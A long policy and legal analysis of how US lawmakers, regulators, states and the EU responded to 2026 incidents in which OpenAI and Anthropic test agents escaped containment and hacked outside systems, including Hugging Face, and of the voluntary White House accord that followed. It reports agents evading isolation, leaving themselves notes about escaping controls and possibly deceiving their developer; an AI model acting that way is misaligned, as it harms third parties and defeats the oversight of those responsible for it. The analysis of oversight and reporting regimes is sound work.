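After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, critics called for an outside inquiry and a legal requirement that developers report such incidents. Trump could have ordered an inquiry on his own authority, but he would have needed a statute to force OpenAI to hand over its records, and Congress had written the available statutes for other purposes.

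### Requests to Trump, Congress and OpenAI

In a 30 July letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 15 policy experts and researchers asked Trump to open an investigation supported by independent auditors. They wanted it to establish how the breach happened, whether existing safeguards and reporting mechanisms were adequate, and how to prevent another breach. Trump could then use the findings to write rules on testing, releasing dangerous models, and what developers must disclose about models they use internally. Samuel Hammond, who had welcomed the June order, signed the letter. Its description of the incident as "diligently reported by OpenAI" was generous, but most of the warnings that OpenAI's staff had missed were not yet public.

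Existing law allowed the investigation that the letter requested, since a president can tell officials to investigate and an agency can hire auditors. However, the auditors would have seen only what OpenAI chose to show them unless they worked with an agency that could compel answers. The signatories sent copies of the letter to the acting attorney general and the secretaries of commerce and homeland security, whose departments have some such powers, and to Kratsios and Cairncross, whose offices don't. The letter's other request, binding rules for all developers, would mostly have needed Congress. There is no public record of Trump ordering the investigation.

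More than 40 organizations called for a congressional investigation in Public Citizen's letter, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident*. They argue that voluntary industry alliances can't compel companies to take part or hold them accountable when something fails. Congress was a sensible choice because its committees can issue subpoenas without waiting for the White House.

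The House cybersecurity subcommittee began by asking OpenAI for a briefing, in a letter of 31 July that set no deadline and did not mention a subpoena. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published the letter, but the subcommittee's Republican chairman, Andy Ogles, signed it along with the top Democrat, Delia Ramirez. They were concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect and stop the attack in real time. They also raised the problem that safeguards can prevent defenders from using AI models to investigate an attack, as had happened to Hugging Face.

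In a letter published by the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand (2026), five Democratic senators asked the administration which legal powers it intended to use to restrict models, which agencies made the decisions, and whether independent experts could take part. The senators warned that sudden restrictions would push customers toward Chinese models, according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026). Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that low cost was a bigger reason to choose Chinese models but agreed that the unpredictability made the problem worse. Because the senators objected to improvised restrictions, an investigation alone would not have satisfied them.

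In *Out of Bounds*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) on 24 August, Mehta (2026) blamed both the developers' security practices and the regulatory structures that oversee AI. A summary from a Mexican university, Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Out of Bounds*, lists enforceable standards for containing models, mandatory reporting of breaches during tests, and stronger requirements for evaluation. As the television station KQ2 pointed out, established laws and protocols govern work with new viruses and radioactive material, but there is no equivalent for testing AI models.

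The administration could have started on Mehta's first recommendation without Congress. NIST can write a containment standard, and the Pentagon and civilian agencies can require their suppliers to follow it. That would cover OpenAI and Anthropic for as long as they want government contracts. Officials would need a new law, or a doubtful reading of an existing one, to enforce the standard against a developer that doesn't sell to the government.

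### What lawmakers thought needed a new law

The bills that followed the breach roughly show which powers members of Congress thought the government lacked. On 23 July, Reuters described the first three of the four proposals below. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) describes the last, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy.

| Proposal | New power or duty | Closest existing power |
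|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican) | The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model | Export controls, which can restrict foreigners' access |
| Audit bill (six House members from both parties) | Developers of the most powerful models would have to undergo security audits by accredited outsiders | Voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's center |
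| Senator Mark Warner's proposal | Developers would have to submit the most powerful models to the NSA before release | Voluntary testing under the June order |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | The main federal hacking law would cover "AI agent operators" | The same law, which requires proof of human intent |

The Lieu–Moran bill would apply in a "loss-of-control scenario", when a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. It covers models that endanger human life or the economy, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which hurt nobody physically and did limited damage. The government also could not have used the bill's shutdown power in time, because OpenAI itself did not connect its models to the attack until a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

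Warner made his proposal before OpenAI's disclosure, though he cited the breach as further support for it. Compulsory testing before release would not have covered OpenAI's research prototype, which the company never planned to release. The audit bill comes closest to addressing the failure. Auditors who examined OpenAI's test environments in June might have learned that agents had got around their isolation in May.

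### Why OpenAI may have had no duty to report

Three state laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, already required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested the Hugging Face breach against this definition. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage, and the breach fits none of those three.

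The fourth kind of incident doesn't require harm, but it must meet three conditions. The model must use deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behavior. And the incident must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the second condition was arguably met, because OpenAI was using the ExploitGym test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, since the models may simply have used every available means to solve the task. Later, in August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Such notes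 could support a finding of deception if the agent was hiding its actions rather than just keeping track of them. The third condition would still be hard to meet, because the breach did not come close to causing mass injury.

Even when these laws apply, a developer has to provide little more than a date and a short summary. The definition also depends on whether a model deceived its developer, which officials often can't tell until they have the facts that a report is supposed to supply.

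Arnold and Llerena would make reporting depend on how much the government could learn about a risk from an incident. An unexpected action, a sign of advanced hacking ability or a security failure could each be enough to require a report, whether or not anyone was hurt. An agency would have the power to refine the rules and demand further details. They would also extend reporting to models that developers use only internally. An earlier proposal, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), called for a legal duty that covered AI systems after their deployment, which would have left out OpenAI's prototype.

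A broader reporting duty could discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting developers combine and anonymize some reports, and protecting their confidential information. On 24 August a panel that included Arnold discussed safe harbors, which limit a company's liability if it meets certain conditions (CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures*). A safe harbor would be reasonable for a near miss that a company finds and reports itself, but it should not prevent victims from recovering their losses.

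Arnold and Llerena also argue that many incidents, including breaches like this one, don't need a full report at once, because a company should first concentrate on stopping the damage. They propose a simple notice followed by a detailed account. July's events show why the first notice should still be quick. OpenAI disclosed the four accounts on other services a week after its first statement. If officials had known earlier that the investigation was incomplete, they could have asked about further victims.

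### Federal reporting rules for cyberattacks

Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) noted on 9 September that Congress had not defined an AI incident or decided who should investigate one. A more general law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, requires companies in sectors such as energy, finance and health care to tell CISA about a substantial cyberattack within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened. CISA can subpoena a covered company that doesn't report.

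These duties take effect only once CISA issues a final regulation, and it had missed its original deadline for doing so. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy group, complained that "reportable incident" still had no settled definition four years after the law passed. There is no sign that the government used the law to obtain information about the July breaches.

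A finished regulation might not have helped much, because the law requires the organization that suffers an attack to report it, not the one whose software carries it out. Hugging Face would have had to report if it counted as critical infrastructure, and it had already gone to law enforcement voluntarily. OpenAI might have had to report the 5 July takeover of its research network if it was a covered company and the takeover was serious enough, but only because the agents happened to attack their own developer first.

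The White House announced its own reporting requirement on 9 October, after Anthropic told officials about Claude's unintended actions on government websites. The Indian news agency IANS was therefore right that the disclosure had led to a directive. Leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the new White House task force, said that notifying the government and repairing the damage was "not optional" for any AI company. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, published the full statement and reported a case that Anthropic had left out of its own report. One of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them, and Anthropic told it about them on 8 October.

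The incident clearly caused the decision, since the statement gives Anthropic's disclosure as the reason for it. The requirement's legal force is much less clear. The statement cites a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, but no statute, deadline or penalty. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the requirement a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. Officials could back it up with export controls or contract terms, as they had done in other disputes, but they can't create a legal duty for every AI company just by declaring one.

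### Reports under the Defense Production Act

President Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 as the legal authority for compulsory reports. Section 705 lets the president demand information, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony when needed to administer the act or to study whether American industry can support national defense. A person who willfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year. The power lasts only while the act is in force, and Congress must periodically renew most of the act.

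Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report test results and how they protected their models. The Commerce Department later proposed making the reports quarterly but had not finished the regulation when Trump revoked the order. Quarterly reports would have been far too slow to warn Hugging Face, but officials could have learned from them how OpenAI isolated its hacking tests if the department had asked. Biden's order focused mainly on protecting models from theft and did not specifically require developers to explain how they stopped a model from getting out.

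Trump could use the same section without reviving the rest of Biden's order. For example, his officials could require the leading developers to answer a survey about failures in their test environments, as part of a study of whether the military can rely on their models. The developers might object, as critics of Biden's order did, that a law about defense production doesn't authorize general supervision of AI. A survey limited to companies that supply the military would be easier to defend than a permanent reporting system for the whole industry.

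The administration is not publicly known to have used the act to demand information about any of the 2026 incidents. In February, Hegseth had threatened to use a different part of the act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions. That was months before critics asked officials to examine whether developers' safeguards worked.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC came closest to the compulsory investigation that critics wanted. On 30 September a spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the investigation began in the summer. The exact date isn't public.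 If the investigation began before 21 July, the Hugging Face breach can't have prompted it, but may have widened it.

On 14 October the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas but are issued before the agency files any lawsuit. A person familiar with the demands told Curi that each was more than 50 pages long and covered documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The spokesperson confirmed this to Curi on the record and said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

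A company can challenge such a demand, and if it refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand. The FTC would still have much more power than Kratsios had in July, because OpenAI would have to justify to a judge why it was withholding its logs from the agency.

The FTC can investigate more conduct than it can punish. To punish a company, it must show that the company's conduct was deceptive or unfair. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to their decisions, so the FTC could act against a company that advertised a degree of safety its own records contradict. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed the FTC to treat a hotel company's poor data security as unfair. But the hotel company had lost its own customers'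 data, while OpenAI's agents broke into another business. The FTC would have to show that the break-in injured consumers, such as the users of the affected services.

The agency generally can't fine a company for its first unfair or deceptive act under this law. It can seek an order requiring better security and outside audits, often for many years, and then ask for penalties if the company breaks it. For the problems OpenAI had, such an order could be more useful than a fine. No complaint against either company over the incidents had become public by the end of October.

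Critics had also asked for an independent investigation. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a co-chair of the president's Super Intelligence Force, and the agency usually keeps the evidence it gathers confidential. Anthropic had warned potential investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the early focus on its executives appeared to confirm this. The demand for testimony arrived on the day the company was pitching its stock market listing. The timing may have been a coincidence, but that would be easier to believe if the investigator had no role in the White House's AI task force.

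### Hacking law and the problem of intent

If a person had broken into Hugging Face and copied its private code, prosecutors would have had a straightforward case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. Some provisions also cover damage caused recklessly or unintentionally, but they still require intentional access.

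Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, an assumption that AI agents now call into question. OpenAI's staff intended their models to attack the targets in a test, but nobody is known to have intended an attack on Hugging Face. Prosecutors might point out that OpenAI resumed hacking tests on 7 July, two days after finding that something had taken control of one of its systems. That could be evidence of carelessness, or perhaps recklessness, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted the agents to enter another company's network.

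Legal experts cited by Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, expected any criminal case to face an extremely high burden for this reason. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared a developer to a tiger owner who doesn't intend the animal to hurt anyone but is responsible for leaving its cage unlocked, though he wasn't sure that AI models were quite like tigers. His comparison fits a civil negligence claim much better than a hacking charge, because negligence depends on what a careful company would have done.

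Mills reported on 13 October that prosecutors had not filed criminal charges over the breach. The Hawley–Murphy bill would address the gap, but Congress would have to decide how careless an operator must be to be criminally liable. If any unintended break-in were a crime, a developer that found one in its old records would have a strong reason not to report it. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes lawmakers and legal experts weighing hacking law against FTC rules and a new federal statute, with no clear answer under existing law.

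States went further than federal prosecutors. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had lost control of its agents at least 80 times and missed warnings (YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026)). The lawsuit could reveal the facts that critics wanted from a federal investigation, because each side in a civil case can normally demand relevant documents from the other. But it could take years or end in a settlement that keeps most of those documents private.

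### A board to investigate incidents

The federal government used to have a board that studied major cyberattacks. Biden called for this Cyber Safety Review Board in a 2021 executive order, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the next year with members from government and private companies. Its best-known report, in 2024, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into officials' email accounts. The department dismissed the board's members in January 2025, in the first days of Trump's second term, while they were examining Chinese attacks on American telephone companies.

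Trump could create a similar board for AI incidents by executive order, and it would come close to what the coalition asked for on 30 July. There is no public sign that he did so in 2026. Such a board could publish a single account of an incident and recommend changes for every developer, whereas an FTC case deals with whether particular companies broke the law. OpenAI had arranged its own outside assessment, but a board would choose its questions independently of the developer.

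The old board had no subpoena power, and neither would a new one created only by order. Microsoft cooperated with the old board's investigation, but another company might not. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can demand evidence because Congress gave it that power. Without similar legislation, an AI board could work alongside an agency that can compel evidence, though confidentiality rules might limit what the agency could share.

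The board's usefulness would depend on its access to evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) groups the causes of an agent's failure into the system itself (such as its training data), the context (such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page), and the agent's reasoning (such as a misunderstood request). To tell these apart, investigators need logs of what the agent did, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. In the Anthropic cases, the company first put most of the blame on how people had set up the tests. After further study, it put more of the blame on the models. A board with only the company's first public account would have repeated the first explanation.

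### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act includes many of the missing powers. It requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, investigate suspected violations and fine a provider up to 3% of its annual sales. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the Commission's AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over the agent attacks. The Commission asked both companies, among other things, whether the breaches had affected organizations in Europe. It was still assessing their replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. However, the law may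 not cover the July breaches, because it exempts research activities and both companies' models were undergoing tests. The reporting duty also has gaps. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), notes that OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a public software library, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Europe had clearer powers than the United States, but more than four months after the first disclosure it had not reached a finding against either company.

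### Why the administration held back

Trump and his advisers mainly repeated their reasons for keeping the June order voluntary. They argued that China would gain if rules slowed American companies down, and Cairncross added that any regulation would soon be out of date. The White House did not comment when Reuters asked in early August about criticism of the limited response.

In the Reuters article, which The Jerusalem Post published as *Donald Trump under bipartisan fire after OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents go rogue*, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon blamed "too cozy a relationship" between the companies and government staff. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, said Trump believed the companies' billionaire owners were on his side. Technology companies and their executives had given more than $300 million to support Trump's 2024 campaign and MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned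 with him. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave the committee $25 million in 2025.

The donations are documented, but there is no record of whether they affected the response to the breach. The administration had opposed most AI regulation from its first week, long before the breach, and its concern about China is probably sincere. The FTC also made demands of OpenAI in October despite the donations. Still, officials never explained why they had treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic, which left room for suspicion that access and money had influenced them.

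By October the administration's tone had changed. The Super Intelligence Force said that innovation would "never be an excuse for compromising national security" and that it would not tolerate delayed notification. Officials had apparently concluded that they could demand reports without giving up the race with China. They could have done so in July, because a duty to report an escaped agent doesn't require a company to delay a model's release, and a short notice takes far less work than the repairs the company has to make anyway.

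## The voluntary accord signed at the White House in September 2026

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short document with no penalties or deadlines. Drafting had begun only the week before, after a month in which people inside the companies had warned about the technology more loudly than ever. With the accord, the White House asked the companies to police themselves, but ten days later it told AI companies that reporting incidents was "not optional".

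### How the alarm led to an agreement

In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to *AISN #81* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026).

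Some company leaders, most prominently Dario Amodei of Anthropic, were also talking about slowing down. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing the company's progress sometimes meant not training a model at all.

Trump opposed slowing AI development, so any response he would sign could not restrict its pace. In a social media post that month, he called fears about AI a "hoax", and on the morning of the meeting he promised he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology.

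Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, drafted the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said that he started thinking about a pact the week before the White House lunch, while sitting next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), he then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent the other executives a draft before the lunch.

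This account relies on anonymous sources, and Meta declined to comment to Politico. But five people familiar with the meeting gave Politico similar accounts, and two of them added that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Zuckerberg had also reportedly spoken to Trump in May, just before Trump called off the first signing of the June order. Zuckerberg therefore seems to have influenced White House AI policy at least twice that year.

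The accord reflected the July break-ins, since the companies promised to stop their models from hacking in unintended ways. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects this promise with disclosures from three signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Meta had reported its own testing incident. Trump also held the lunch to calm local opposition to data centers, and said the executives had agreed to give more money to schools or take steps to reduce energy costs.

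### What the companies promised

Trump posted the text on his social network that evening. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Other outlets use the name White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the wording and signatories match, so the two names almost certainly refer to the same document. The companies committed to "four layers of controls and audits" and to regular meetings.

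The innermost layer is "robust internal controls". Companies are to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, during training and deployment, with attention to cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They are also to ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. This goes further than the June order and would have covered OpenAI's research prototype.

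Outsiders would have trouble checking these controls, partly because the companies did not define "robust". Victims may report a break-in, as Hugging Face did, but those Anthropic contacted in July had noticed nothing. The promise also adds little to existing practice. The leading developers already have such guardrails, which don't always work (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

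Each company is also to "empower" an internal team to make sure the controls work and problems get fixed. Only insiders can tell whether such a team has real power. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI already had staff who recognized the danger but could not make their superiors act. The accord does not give the new teams the right to stop a test or to take a warning outside the company.

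The third layer is an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work as intended. A company could easily prove that it has hired an auditor, but it makes the choice itself, no public body has to approve that choice, and nobody has to publish the findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair. Congress faced a similar question after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had also paid its auditor large consulting fees. In 2002 Congress created a board that inspects the auditors of listed companies and can punish them. No equivalent board oversees AI auditors, although a startup called AIUC published a standard for AI audits in 2025.

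The words "as intended" also limit what an audit can find. An auditor who compares a control with the company's design will notice if it was set up incorrectly, which could have caught the open internet connection in Anthropic's hacking tests. The comparison would be less useful for finding a barrier that works as designed but is too weak to hold a capable agent. To find that flaw, the auditor has to attack the barrier or judge the design itself, and the companies did not commit to either.

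Finally, an independent committee of each company's board is to receive reports from all these people and make sure the company fixes the problems. Investors can check this most easily at publicly traded companies, which disclose who sits on their main board committees and which directors count as independent, but they can't see whether the committee asks hard questions. OpenAI set up an independent safety committee of its board in 2024, and its agents still broke into Hugging Face two years later.

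The companies are to use their regular meetings to write safety standards and best practices, and to update them as models improve. None of the commitments includes telling the government about an incident.

### Who signed and who stayed out

Six executives signed the accord with Trump: Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk for xAI, and Huang for Nvidia. Trump's signature gave the document prestige, but only the companies made commitments, and the accord assigned no task to any federal agency.

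Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch. Both companies rent out the computing power that other developers use to train and run their models, so their absence leaves a large gap. Microsoft, at least, was not opposed to controls. In December, its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) went much further than the accord, arguing that it was time to make government testing of the most advanced models before release "mandatory under the rule of law".

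### What "morally binding" means in law

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Courts do not enforce purely moral obligations, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable. A contract normally requires each side to give something in exchange, terms clear enough for a judge to apply, and an intention to be bound. The companies received nothing specific for their promises, the word "robust" is too vague to apply, and Trump's description suggests that nobody meant to create legal duties.

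A company that breaks its promises could still face legal action for misleading people. The FTC, which was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, can act against deceptive practices without a contract, and it generally doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive. There is a precedent in Safe Harbor, a voluntary scheme in which American companies promised to protect Europeans' personal data. The FTC brought cases against companies that still claimed to be members after their membership had lapsed.

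By the same reasoning, a developer that told customers it had an independent auditor but had never hired one would be easy to pursue. It would be much harder to pursue a developer whose controls turned out to be weak, because "robust" is closer to an opinion than a fact. The companies wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, which makes it somewhat easier to show that the promise mattered to consumers.

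The accord has no timetable, which helps the companies. A signatory with no outside auditor by December could say it was still looking for one. Without a deadline, a company breaks its commitment only if it drops it or falsely claims to have fulfilled it.

Investors may have a stronger claim than customers. Companies that sell shares to the public are liable for false statements that matter to investors, and Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing when Amodei signed the accord. Courts often dismiss suits over general statements of good intentions, but a false statement about a board committee or an audit is specific enough to check.

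Trump cannot fine a company for breaking the accord, but in June his administration had shown through its treatment of Anthropic what it could do under export law. Amodei signed four days after an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. He had good reasons to stay on friendly terms with the White House, whatever he thought of the text. He told reporters afterward that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

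### The commitments of July 2023

The White House had tried voluntary commitments before. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, made commitments to President Biden. Eight more had joined by that September, and Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Of the six companies in the 2026 accord, only xAI had not made the earlier commitments.

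| Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external security tests before release | Monitoring during training and deployment |
| Security | Protect unreleased models from theft | Stop models from hacking other systems |
| Government | Share information about risks | No commitment |
| Public | Publish models' abilities and limits | No commitment |
| Oversight | Independent experts carry out some of the tests | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee |
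| Future law | White House planned an order and legislation | "May make sense" over time |

The accord is better than the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* on how a company supervises itself, but worse on what outsiders can learn. It also came with a weaker threat of binding rules. In the earlier document, officials announced that they were already writing an executive order and would seek legislation. Biden's order, which included compulsory reporting, followed about three months later. In 2026 the signatories themselves raised the possibility of turning their steps into law, while the president was promising not to restrict them.

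Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how well 16 companies had kept the 2023 promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into detailed criteria and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting models from theft, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 got zero.

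Some companies with low scores may have kept their promises but said little about their security, since a detailed description of a company's defenses can help attackers. But if researchers can't tell which companies keep their promises, neither can customers or members of Congress. The researchers therefore recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a way that others can verify. The 2026 signatories did not promise this, so a similar study of the accord would probably have even less evidence to use.

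OpenAI had the highest score for documented compliance with the 2023 commitments, but its agents caused the most serious known incident of July 2026. Those commitments dealt with people stealing a model and barely covered a model escaping on its own. A company can comply with them and still be unprepared for newer risks, which is a good argument for the regular updates that the accord calls for.

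### The antitrust dispute

Competitors who agree on how to develop their products risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't have to wait for one. On 18 September, eleven days before the signing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that includes Musk's xAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

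Whether Amodei or Altman was right depends on what the companies want to do together. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If developers shared a method for testing models or warned each other about a flaw, courts would normally weigh the benefits against any harm to competition, and the companies would have a good defense. Altman's view fits this kind of work.

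An agreement to delay new models is far riskier because it limits what customers can buy. A safety motive may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule under which engineers refused to bid against each other on price. The engineers argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the court answered that Congress had already chosen competition and that a profession could not defend its rule by arguing that competition itself was unsafe. AI companies that agreed among themselves to slow down would be making much the same argument, so Amodei had reason to want a waiver for such an agreement.

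The subscribers need evidence of an agreement, and several executives can publicly express the same opinion without having agreed to anything. Companies are also generally free to ask the government for rules that would slow all of them down. But competitors can use public statements to signal their plans to each other, so a judge might want to see what the executives said in private.

The suit could have gone ahead even if the Justice Department had promised not to prosecute, because private customers can sue for three times their losses. Trump's signature on the accord doesn't protect the companies either, because only Congress can grant an exemption from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend an arrangement to prop up prices on the grounds that officials had known about it and gone along with it.

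Section 708 of the Defense Production Act provides an antitrust defense that might fit the accord, though the published text does not invoke it. Companies that join a voluntary agreement for national defense under this section can raise this defense, including against private claims. The president has to find that the agreement is needed, and the attorney general and the FTC supervise it. Officials used this section during the COVID-19 pandemic so that competitors could coordinate medical supplies.

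Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their preference makes sense for the meetings the accord describes. Regulators could tell the companies which subjects to avoid, such as prices and release dates, without giving them cover for a cartel. Guidance would not be enough for an actual slowdown.

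The accord seems fairly safe under antitrust law because the companies did not promise to delay anything. All four defendants had joined it, and they would have been foolish to put a slowdown in writing less than two weeks after the lawsuit. Antitrust law probably wasn't the main obstacle to a slowdown, though, since Trump had rejected one.

### Whether an industry can police itself

The signatories agreed to write standards together, and Trump said he would name about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". Together, these plans resemble an industry self-regulatory body. AI companies already had a weak one, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 to share safety research. It cannot punish its members.

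Supporters of this approach can point out that Zuckerberg went from an idea at dinner to six signatures in about a week, while Congress had passed no general AI law in years. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, and that this freedom also helps companies make their models safer. The companies know their systems best, and they can revise a standard much faster than an agency can revise a rule. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The accord also leaves room for a later law, which could build on the teams and audits already in place.

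Critics doubted that the companies had the right incentives. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents, whose consequences he expected to get worse as models improve. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research center at Harvard, wanted legal liability and regulation because developers are racing each other and other people bear the consequences. A voluntary pledge can't easily address that race, because a company that spends months fixing a weak control may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and the rival faces no penalty under the accord.

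The experience of other industries supports the critics on penalties, but it doesn't rule out self-regulation. American chemical companies started a program called Responsible Care after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than companies outside the program. The paper suggested that companies with poor records had joined for the reputation, since the program did not punish members who failed to improve.

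Nuclear power companies did better after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. They set up an institute that inspects every plant and grades it in front of the other companies' chief executives, who know that another accident could ruin them all. A federal regulator that can close plants backs up the institute. Wall Street brokers also have a self-regulatory body that can fine or expel them, but Congress made membership compulsory for most brokers and assigned a federal agency to supervise the body.

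AI companies share the nuclear industry's motive, because a disaster at one developer would hurt the others, but they lack its regulator and inspections. They could arrange inspections themselves by letting a common body choose the auditors and publish a grade for each company. However, they can't create a regulator, and without one, Microsoft, Amazon or any new developer can decline to take part.

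## The Super Intelligence Force and its 120-day review

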